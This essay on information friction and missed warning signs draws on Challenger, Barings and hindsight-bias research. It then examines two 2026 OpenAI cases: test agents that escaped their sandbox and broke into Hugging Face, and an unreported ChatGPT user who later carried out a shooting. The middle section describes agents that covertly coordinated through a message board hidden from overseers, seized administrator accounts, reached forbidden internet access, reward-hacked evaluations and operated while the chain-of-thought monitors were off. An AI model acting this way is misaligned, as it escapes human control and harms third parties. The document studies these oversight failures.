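# Information friction and missed warning signs in AI oversight

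## What information friction is and how it can hide a warning

Information friction is anything that makes it slow, difficult or impossible for people in an organisation to find or receive information it already holds. It matters when someone has to recognise a danger from scattered records, as people overseeing AI often do. AI companies log flagged conversations, banned accounts, outside complaints and odd behaviour that engineers notice in models under test. Regulators keep inspection notes, incident reports and letters from the public. After a disaster, investigators often discover that an organisation had held evidence of the danger for months or years, spread across places where the person making the decision did not look.

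Better search would sometimes have prevented the harm, but it doesn't help when people read a warning in full and think little of it, or when they follow a referral threshold that is too high. A referral threshold is the rule that says how strong the evidence must be before a case goes to the police, a regulator or senior staff. A new database fixes neither problem, and an organisation that mistakes bad judgement for friction may well buy one and still miss the next warning.

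Three terms help distinguish these explanations. Retrieval cost is the time, effort, permission and knowledge a person needs to find an existing record. A silo is a team or store of records whose information others cannot see or do not know about. Linkage means establishing that two records concern the same person, account, model, part or event.

Suppose one boiler in a block of flats is leaking carbon monoxide. A tenant complains of headaches to the caretaker, who writes the complaint in a paper logbook under the tenant's surname. A heating contractor notices soot around the boiler and records it in a job system under the boiler's serial number. A neighbour emails the letting office about heavy condensation on the windows of flat 9. The company that runs the building, or its contractor, holds all three records. Its safety officer could ask the caretaker about complaints, but the caretaker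 is away until Monday and would then have to search the logbook. That delay and effort are the retrieval cost. The contractor's job system is a silo, because the officer has never heard of it. Even with all three records, the officer would still face the problem of linkage, which is working out that the surname, the serial number and the flat number all belong to the same flat.

### Where a warning can get lost

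The boiler warning can fail at five points on its way to somebody who turns off the gas.

1. Nobody records it. The tenant puts the headaches down to a cold and never mentions them.
2. Nobody finds the record. The entry sits in the logbook, and the officer does not ask for the logbook.
3. Nobody joins it to the other records. The officer reads about the soot one week and the headaches the next, and does not realise that they concern one flat.
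4. The person who reads it judges it unimportant. Headaches are common, and so is soot.
5. Nobody acts on it. The officer wants the boiler off, but the order needs a manager's signature and the manager is on leave.

In the strict sense, information friction is only a failure to find a record or connect it to others. It doesn't include cases where the tenant never reported the problem, or where the officer read every record and dismissed the problem. The distinction is harder to see when an assistant reads all the records and sends the officer only one line, "minor heating complaints, flat 9". The officer then judges the warning unimportant without ever having received it. To an outsider this looks like poor judgement, but the failure was in getting the evidence to the officer.

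Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, reviewed research on why organisations overlook warnings and divided the causes somewhat differently. In an epistemic blind spot, people disregard a warning because it does not fit what they already believe. In risk denial, they register the warning, often in a formal report, but discount it. In a structural impediment, people recognise the warning, but the organisation's rules and roles leave them with incomplete information or an ineffective response. Blind spots and denial are failures of judgement, which no search tool would fix. Barings, the British merchant bank, is a clear example. In mid-1994 an internal audit reported that Nick Leeson ran both the front office and the back office of the bank's futures business in Singapore, and recommended splitting the two roles. The chief executive of the investment bank, the finance director and the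 chief operating officer all saw the report. Leeson still held both roles in February 1995, when about $1 billion of unauthorised trading losses bankrupted Barings.

Judgement can also explain why a record is missing. After foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in 2003, staff made three requests for in-orbit images of the damage. Managers turned down all three, partly because they did not think foam could pose a critical threat, so there were no images for a later search to find.

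### Why a reviewer stops searching

A simple model shows how friction works on a sensible person. A reviewer has a case open and could look in another store of records. Let *p* be the chance, as the reviewer sees it, that the store holds something useful, *V* the value of such a find to the reviewer, and *C* the retrieval cost. The reviewer looks only if

*p* × *V* > *C*.

As an invented example, suppose that asking another team for its file takes 20 minutes, and the reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that it contains anything useful. The request is worthwhile only if finding something is worth more than 2,000 minutes of work, or about 33 hours. It may easily be worth that to the company, which would have to live with a missed danger. It is worth very little to a reviewer whose manager counts cases closed per day, and it may even count against the reviewer, since it turns a case that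 was ready to close into one that takes all afternoon. So the reviewer closes the case without asking and, by the manager's measure, has done the job well. Value in the model means value to the person searching, so the company's losses count only to the extent that its managers make them the reviewer's concern.

Economists call it a multitasking problem when people put their effort into the parts of a job that are easy to count, at the expense of the parts that are not. In *Why organizations fail*, Garicano and Rayo (2015) separate failures in which people do not want to act in the organisation's interest from failures in which they lack the information to do so. A reviewer who searches too little fits both categories, because the reviewer lacks information that the incentives gave them too little reason to look for.

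Making requests faster helps, up to a point. With a one-in-100 chance of finding something, cutting the request from 20 minutes to one means a find has to be worth only 100 minutes to the reviewer, rather than 2,000, to justify the search. But a reviewer who gains nothing from a find has no reason to search, however quick the request is, and will see the other record only if the system displays it automatically. Reviewers also won't search a silo they don't know exists, because they see no chance of finding anything there. Experience lowers their estimate of the chance too. Real dangers are rare and most searches find nothing, so a reviewer who has made fifty fruitless requests has some reason to skip the next one.

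The closest test of how well this describes real offices is probably *A Relational View of Information Seeking and Learning in Social Networks* (Borgatti and Cross, 2003), which studied when people turn to a colleague for information. It proposed that this depends on whether they know what the colleague knows, value it, can get timely access to the colleague's thinking, and expect the cost of asking to be acceptable. Results from two research sites strongly supported the model, except for the cost variable. This is a reason for some caution about the *C* in the formula, and it hints that not knowing what others hold may matter more than the time a request takes. However, the study was about asking people, and searching records may differ. Experiments that changed search costs directly give closer evidence on this point.

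Records can also be hard to retrieve partly because the team that owns them doesn't want to share them. Sales (2009) argued in *Share and Share Alike* that intelligence agencies withhold information from each other because they see sharing as a threat to things they value, such as their autonomy and their influence over senior policymakers.

### What joining records does to the odds

Information friction becomes dangerous when people can see a warning only by reading several records together. It would be little more than a nuisance if each record showed the warning on its own.

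Suppose that the odds that any one account on some service belongs to a person planning serious harm are 1 to 10,000: one real threat for every 10,000 harmless accounts. Three teams each hold one signal about a certain account, say a flagged conversation, an earlier ban under another email address and a complaint from a member of the public. Each signal is ten times as common among real threats as among harmless accounts. Statisticians call that ten the likelihood ratio:

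likelihood ratio = P(signal, if the threat is real) ÷ P(signal, if the account is harmless).

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability based on evidence, each independent signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The table applies this to a service with 1,000 real threats and 10 million harmless accounts, assuming each signal appears in half of the real threats and 5% of the harmless accounts. Under the service's current policy, staff should act when the odds of a real threat are 1 to 20 or higher.

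| Signals in front of the reviewer | Odds of a real threat | Real threats that fit | Harmless accounts that fit | Does the rule call for action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | No |
| One | 1 to 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 | No |
| Two | 1 to 100 | 250 | 25,000 | No |
| All three | 1 to 10 | 125 | 1,250 | Yes |

Each of the three teams applies the rule correctly and closes its case. The organisation still misses the threat, because the rule catches it only when all three records are joined.

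To act on a single signal, the organisation would have to lower its threshold to odds of 1 to 1,000, and each signal alone would then flag 500,500 accounts. Joining the records improves the odds a great deal by narrowing the group to the 1,375 accounts that show all three signals. But ten of every eleven of those accounts are harmless, and seven in eight of the real threats never show all three signals.

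Multiplying the factors is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that among real threats, and separately among harmless accounts, the presence of one signal makes the others no more likely. Often they are not independent. A novelist who writes violent scenes may trip the same filter twice, under two email addresses, and then draw a complaint from somebody who read the same scenes. All three records reflect one fact, so the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. In a milder case, the first signal multiplies the odds by 10, the second by 3 and the third by 2. Together they multiply the odds by 60, to about 1 to 167, and the rule does not fire. Reaching 1 to 20 takes a combined factor of 500, so if the first signal contributes 10, the other two must contribute about 7 each. Dependence can also make a combination stronger evidence than the product of its parts. For example, two purchases may each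 be ordinary, but harmless people may very rarely make both.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study that revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, models an analyst in this position, whose signals may be independent or correlated. The analyst must also choose whether to warn now or wait until more is known, a choice the table leaves out. In practice, a linked file has to show where each signal came from. Otherwise, joining the records may only lead a reviewer to count one fact three times.

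### Signals, noise and slow disasters

The language of signals comes from Roberta Wohlstetter, a military analyst who wrote *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). A signal is evidence that points to the real danger, and noise is the mass of other evidence around it. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarises her theory that the attack surprised the United States because Americans did not see the signals amid the noise. The half-million harmless accounts in the table are noise in her sense. Noise makes the right record harder to find and leads a reviewer to give it less weight once found, and collecting more records worsens both problems. Scholars still dispute whether any reform can prevent such intelligence failures.

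The British sociologist Barry Turner studied how missed warnings accumulate before a disaster. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he examined 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government had published over eleven years, according to Choo. The retrospective *Barry Turner* (2023) describes the sequence he found. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. Events that conflict with those beliefs then accumulate during an incubation period, but people overlook or misread them. A precipitating event exposes what has accumulated, and the disaster follows.

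Some of Turner's reasons why people miss events during incubation are plainly friction, such as the difficulty of handling information in complex situations. Others are habits of mind: rigid beliefs, attention to a decoy problem that obscures a bigger one, disregard for complaints from outsiders, and reluctance to fear the worst. Choo reports a shorter list from Turner of reasons why people did not attend to information that was available. Irrelevant material buried it, it arrived only at the moment of crisis, or the recipient was passive or failed to put the pieces together. The American sociologist Charles Perrow, whom *Barry Turner* quotes on the subject, called accident investigations "left censored" because they examine only systems that failed. Turner's evidence, eighty-four reports on disasters, therefore cannot show how many organisations have the same problems for decades and come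 to no harm.

Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied one disaster. The space shuttle Challenger disintegrated 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when the rubber-like O-rings that sealed a joint in a booster rocket failed. O-rings had suffered damage on earlier flights for years, yet nobody responsible for safety had stepped in. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) attributes this partly to knowledge being dispersed among silos inside NASA, the American space agency. Vaughan calls the wider problem structural secrecy, though it doesn't require anyone to conceal anything. Her *System Effects* defines it as the way an organisation's structure, and people's dependence on others for information, hide the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it.

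Before each launch, NASA held a review in four tiers. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts that engineers at the lowest tier brought thick packages of charts and argued for whole days. By the top tier, the charts had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes, and the contradictory data were gone. NASA's external safety panel was independent, but it inspected only at long intervals and heard of a problem only if the engineers themselves had defined it as serious.

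But friction alone does not explain Challenger, and Vaughan does not claim that it does. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage, and the problem was how they defined the risk. The signals looked mixed to the engineers because flights with damage were followed by flights without it, and weak because the damage came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. When the damage became frequent, it became routine, and each safe return made it look more acceptable. In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor that built the boosters, warned in a memo of a "catastrophe". The word sounds alarming today, but at NASA it was an official category for the consequences of a failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters. In the terms of the table, a label attached to that many parts has a likelihood ratio not far above one, so even a manager who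 had the memo in hand would have learned little from it.

### Hindsight and the counterfactual question

That memo reads differently now because the reader knows what happened. Wohlstetter wrote that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear". The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff set out to measure this effect. In *Hindsight bias*, he describes her book as a strong influence on his doctoral work. His experiments date from 1975, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the original paper.

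In the first experiment, students in Israel read a roughly 150-word description of an unfamiliar historical event or clinical case, with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same text with an added sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one. For most of these groups, the sentence was false. One version described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, across six versions of the experiment, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had been told it happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds, and the effect was stronger for outcomes that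 had seemed unlikely, as disasters often do.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who had read that the British won gave more importance to the remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp setbacks than students who knew no outcome did. Similarly, an inquiry that picks out one telling memo from an archive is judging the memo's importance with the outcome already known.

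Trying to ignore the outcome did not remove the effect. Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as they would have done had they not known what happened, and they still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points too high on average. Another 94 students, asked to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know the outcome, overshot by 8.7 points. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average shift of 0.60 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known, is therefore well enough supported to guard against, though the 10.8-point figure may not hold in other settings.

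Information friction can distort official inquiries as well as questionnaires. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference on the eve of the Challenger launch. Vaughan found that the presidential commission investigating the accident called the seven who had opposed launching but none of those who had favoured it. Short of time, the commission's members searched the archive by key words and names, which separated documents from their context. According to the commission's report, Leon Ray, a NASA technician, wrote in 1977 that the booster design was unacceptable. Vaughan found the memo, in which Ray had called it unacceptable to make "no change" to the design. Ray later joined the team that carried out changes he had listed. So an inquiry's account of an obvious warning needs checking against what the document meant to the people who first read it.

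A missed warning can be blamed on friction only if the rules and habits of the time would have led to action had the reviewer seen the missing record. In the worked example they would have, because the joined records reach 1 to 10 and the rule requires action at 1 to 20. If the rule required action only at 1 to 5, the same records would not have led to action even when joined, so the fault would lie with the threshold rather than the silos.

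The best evidence about a real case dates from before the outcome: the wording of the rule then in force, how the same reviewers handled similar files, and how much other work they had. Later testimony deserves less weight, even from careful witnesses. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff asked people how likely various results were, and weeks or months later he asked them to recall their answers. For the results they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. Similarly, a reviewer who says after a disaster that the missing file would have changed everything may be sincere but wrong.

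## OpenAI's missed signals before its agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. These agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

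People at OpenAI had seen part of this behaviour more than six weeks earlier. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents had begun leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI calls this improvised channel a message board. Some staff knew about it in May and others learned of it in June, but the leaders who decided to restart the tests in July did not understand it.

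The best evidence on the scale comes from three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

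The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The events in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's handling of the affair were out of scope. Their work therefore provides independent evidence of what the agents did, but very little about what people at OpenAI knew. Jackson and Ford (2026) objected in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw".

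The account of what staff knew comes mostly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, the same day as the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report beforehand or check its claims. The table matches the report's main dates to the five points at which a warning can get lost.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did | Where the warning got lost |
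|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Unclear: the team may not have recorded it, thought it important or acted on it |
| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to agents using the board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | They judged it unimportant |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed, and responders found an administrator-level takeover | Nobody joined it to the earlier sightings |
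| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests | The leaders of incident response had not found, or not understood, the evidence of the board |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer | Nobody joined Hugging Face's break-in to OpenAI's own tests |
| 19 July | Staff investigated an alert and began stopping the tests | Not lost, but nobody yet saw the link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Staff matched credentials with Hugging Face | Not lost |

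### The sightings in May and June

OpenAI devotes one sentence of the technical report to the late-May sighting. It does not name the team, or say whether the team wrote anything down or told anyone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that the company saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. That may well be a fair description of the outcome, but OpenAI reports only one explicit decision to let a run continue, on 27 June.

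More than one team may have known about the boards. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, and mention in a footnote that several people described the models' general tendency, since at least May, to set up improvised boards. But these conversations took place in late July and August, when OpenAI was already going through old transcripts, so the researchers may have known about the tendency at the time or learned of it only after the break-in.

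On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections, inside the research environment. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. They already had the evidence, so this was a failure of judgement that better search could not have fixed.

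Even so, the responders seem to have missed two accounts with administrator powers, which agents had created on the evening of 26 June when they gained administrator control of Artifactory. The only discovery of such an account that OpenAI mentions was on 5 July, and responders took Artifactory offline that day. Had the on-call staff found the accounts on 27 June, they would probably have taken it offline about a week earlier. Of all the signals before the break-in, this is the clearest case where having the missing record would probably have changed the response. One reservation is that the service had already failed by 5 July, so taking it offline was much less disruptive than it would have been on 27 June.

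The June decision is also the best evidence of what would have happened if the May team had told someone with the power to stop a run. It suggests the run would have continued, perhaps after somebody closed the agents' route to the internet.

A small repair in May might have done more good than the same repair in July, because the model behind most of the attack was still in training in May. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the board on 8 July had trained while the first board and the internet access were available. It later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as training went on. Closing the board in May might have prevented the model from learning some of this behaviour. Nobody can test that now, and the team in May couldn't have known how much its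 observation might matter.

### The restart on 7 July

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account, unapproved storage areas and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they also blocked the weaknesses they had found, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

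At that point, in OpenAI's words, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The clearest sign of information friction in the case is that on-call staff had already known about the board for ten days, and another team for about six weeks.

However, the wording covers both a lack of information, in leaders who had never heard of the board, and a misjudgement, in leaders who had heard of it but seen no significance in it. OpenAI does not say which applied to whom. The repair also made the evidence harder to find. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report, mentions that rebuilding Artifactory cleared the message board as a side effect. The old notes survived only in the copy that responders had kept.

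There is a good argument that the leaders would have delayed the restart had they known about the message board, because it changed what the repair had to do. If agents work alone, blocking a weakness that one of them has found is a sensible fix, since the next agent has to start from nothing. But if they share notes, one success can spread to hundreds of agents, so the repair also has to stop the communication. OpenAI's responders blocked particular weaknesses. On 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet by a new route and rebuilt the board by putting their messages in folder names.

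On the other hand, the on-call staff knew about the board on 27 June and let the run continue. Combining the sightings would have helped less than it might seem, because they shared an innocent explanation, that a hacking test makes agents behave like hackers. Someone who believed this would have expected forbidden internet access, a port sweep and a takeover of Artifactory to occur together, so the three records would not have counted as independent signals. The staff probably also had no clear rule for deciding what to do. OpenAI already had an incident-response plan for AI safety, but it began adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer did not intend) only after the break-in.

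OpenAI's leaders would probably have delayed the restart or widened the repair if they had known about the board. This conclusion is based on what the board implied for the repair, because OpenAI has published nothing about how they handled similar cases.

### Records that nobody was reading

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and continued the attack until 13 July. OpenAI reports no alert about them between the restart and 19 July, although it had a detailed record of their actions. The agents wrote out their reasoning before acting, and some wrote explicitly that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised.

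OpenAI had software, known as chain-of-thought monitors, that could read this reasoning. The monitors covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI says they did not run on the evaluations in this incident, and nobody found the warning.

People would have needed a very long time to find the warning by reading. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long and many running to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, to have other AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents made errors that the researchers sometimes did not catch for a while. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. Using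 AI to read transcripts greatly reduces the work of finding a warning, but people must spend some of the time saved checking the AI's findings.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident during its investigation, so success on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch a different one. An alert also helps only if people act on it. Responders traced the 27 June alert correctly but let the run continue. With the same on-call habits, they might have done so again even if the monitors had been running on 9 or 10 July.

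### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI already had records of agents communicating without permission, reaching the internet and taking over an internal service, but nobody connected them to the announcement.

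The link is easier to see in hindsight. Another company's agent, or one run by criminals, could have been responsible for the break-in, and OpenAI's responders believed they had fixed the problem in Artifactory. Still, if someone had made the connection on 17 July, OpenAI would almost certainly have acted, because it blocked the whole evaluation on the day it did make the link. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, which had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but it might have stopped agents from gaining administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI on 19 July.

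A separate attack led OpenAI to discover that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The activity behind the alert had played no part in the break-in, and without it OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the discovery.

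Even on 19 July, OpenAI staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. They found it the next day through three identifiers that both companies had come across: Hugging Face credentials, an account on an outside storage service, and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service. The agents had kept stolen material in the storage account, and the files that responders preserved from it included the credentials. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response.

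This is the most reliable kind of linkage, and it did not require anyone to decide whether the agents' behaviour seemed worrying. A credential is in effect a long random string, so the same one is very unlikely to turn up in two unrelated investigations. A single match therefore has a likelihood ratio far above the tens in the worked example of three joined signals.

But each company had only part of the evidence needed to make the match. When they spoke on 17 July, OpenAI had not yet found the credentials it needed to compare. If Hugging Face already had the network name, a single question about it could have settled the matter three days earlier, but OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the name.

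The first public statement, on 21 July, credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). This was accurate for the 19 July alert, but the statement did not mention the sightings in May and June. OpenAI disclosed the earlier sightings five weeks later, at a time it chose; Constantin noted that Europe's rules might not cover the model involved.

### Missed signals or normal behaviour?

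In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in its shorter account of the same date it wrote that they "should have". The first wording allows that staff acted reasonably given what they knew, but with the second OpenAI admits that they fell short. The shorter account also lists weaknesses in escalation, the passing of warning signs to people with more authority, among the causes of the incident.

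Both versions include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", which deserves to be taken seriously because everyone who now reads about a message board in May knows where it led. That leaves them open to the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured. But some of the evidence against OpenAI does not depend on the outcome. The company had forbidden internet access in the runs where agents obtained it, and had intended the agents to work separately, so the people who saw the board were looking at a breach of existing rules.

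Journalists quickly described a series of missed chances. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", and Jackson and Ford listed missed chances in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Other critics go further and argue that staff saw the signals but thought them normal.

A port sweep looks like normal activity during a hacking test. Models also constantly look for shortcuts to a good score, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI describes it as a common problem in training and evaluations and says it usually fixes it with a patch. After many shortcuts that led only to a patch, another would not have seemed alarming. Vaughan found a similar pattern in NASA's response to damaged O-rings.

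This explanation fits 27 June very well and late May fairly well. It also helps explain why staff reacted differently on 19 July. The alert that day concerned suspicious use of the company's own accounts, which any security team would recognise as a possible break-in. A message board between agents was a new kind of event, and OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

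This explanation fits 7 July less well if the leaders really did not know about the board. But the earlier judgement may be why they did not know. Someone who thinks an observation is normal has little reason to report it, so it never reaches the next person who has to make a decision. By July the result was information friction, but it began when people who saw the evidence did not think it worth passing on. A better search system would have helped the leaders only if those people had recorded what they saw.

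Other evidence suggests that top executives also showed bad judgement. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees warned them by email about security during model testing, months before the incident. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the newspaper's summary of the emails, in which the employees worried that staff were not properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The employees said that no additional security measures followed. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, blames greed and wants the management replaced.

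If the newspaper's account is right, this written warning reached people with the power to act, and they put the schedule first. It also pointed to a gap that OpenAI later acknowledged, which was that its monitors were not running on these evaluations. But the emails warned of a general weakness and, as far as the reporting shows, did not mention the message board, so they do not establish that executives knew what the agents were doing.

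*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same investigation, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson said the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but recognises it must improve faster. Employees said its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most of the day-to-day security decisions.

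Fear of punishment could also stop staff from reporting what they see. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three former employees alleged that OpenAI had dismissed them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information. The dismissals came around the start of October, so they cannot explain why anyone kept quiet in May. But if colleagues believe the allegation, whether or not it is true, they could be less willing to report future warning signs.

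### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's main organisational remedy is to add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol has four parts:

- Triggers based on severity will set out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate. They include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.
- An escalation procedure will cover warnings from employees as well as those from automated monitors.
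- The plan will specify which teams have to take part in a response.
- It will also settle who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

The triggers most directly address the failures of May and June. Agents had got around their network restrictions and coordinated without permission, and the new rules require escalation of either, whatever the first person to see it thinks. The rules on restarts are relevant to the decision of 7 July, though the people with authority over restarts will still need to know what their colleagues have seen.

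Another change shifts the burden of proof. On 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Now, when the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This lowers the threshold for action considerably, but staff still decide what counts as a false alarm. Someone who regards message boards as normal could dismiss an alert well within the half-hour, and frequent false alarms would make dismissing alerts more tempting.

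The plan does less to link related observations. OpenAI wants clear visibility and ownership of safety, security and alignment concerns, but its incident response plan describes no shared case file where the May team could have logged its observation and the July responders could have found it. Escalation would make up for this when an observation is serious enough to meet a trigger, but weaker signals that matter only in combination could still stay scattered among teams.

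Some of the changes were in force by 26 August. OpenAI had connected its monitors to automatic alerts and required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It had also paused such training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI was still developing the severity triggers, a tool to halt a whole class of evaluations at once, and a system to end a run when nobody answers an alert. A separate review of how the company responds to alignment incidents was continuing. By 30 September, according to 杨, OpenAI had slowed some of its development work and paused the release of GPT-6.1.

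## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooter's two accounts

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence and decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026 that user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She injured about two dozen others before killing herself. After the police named her, OpenAI found that she had been using a second account.

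O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, sixteen days after the shooting. Software detected the first account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account but made no referral. The reviewers could already read the flagged conversations, so better search would not have changed what they knew about that account, but it might have led them to the second one. Other warning signs were in the records of the police and of Roblox, an online gaming platform, which OpenAI could not search.

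### The referral threshold

Under the rule in force in June 2025, OpenAI referred a user to the police when it found "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary wrote that the reviewers had not identified such planning from what they could see at the time. On an ordinary reading, planning is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if the attack is likely to come soon. Someone who repeatedly describes shootings without mentioning a date could easily fail to meet the "imminent" requirement, however sincere the descriptions seem.

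OpenAI had loosened the rule by the time of the letter. The newer criteria allow for the possibility that a user is close to violence without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account it banned in June 2025 today, it would refer it.

If O'Leary is right, the evidence in the June file was sufficient and the threshold was too high. However, everyone who reread the file in February 2026 knew what the account holder had done, so hindsight bias may have shaped O'Leary's answer. A fairer test of the new criteria would be to mix the file with similar old ones and give them all to reviewers who don't recognise the case.

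In June, about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They decided against it because the activity did not meet the criteria for an imminent threat. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in April 2026 that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

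The victims' lawyers give a different account of who decided not to tell the police. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints on 2 September. The main new allegation, according to Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, is that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or somebody under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. Lawyers use that phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but cannot yet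 prove at first hand.

OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" to say Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators report to him rather than Lehane, and denied that political or public-relations factors played a part. The statement Bond quotes does not address whether any investigator recommended a referral, and no court has yet decided which version is correct.

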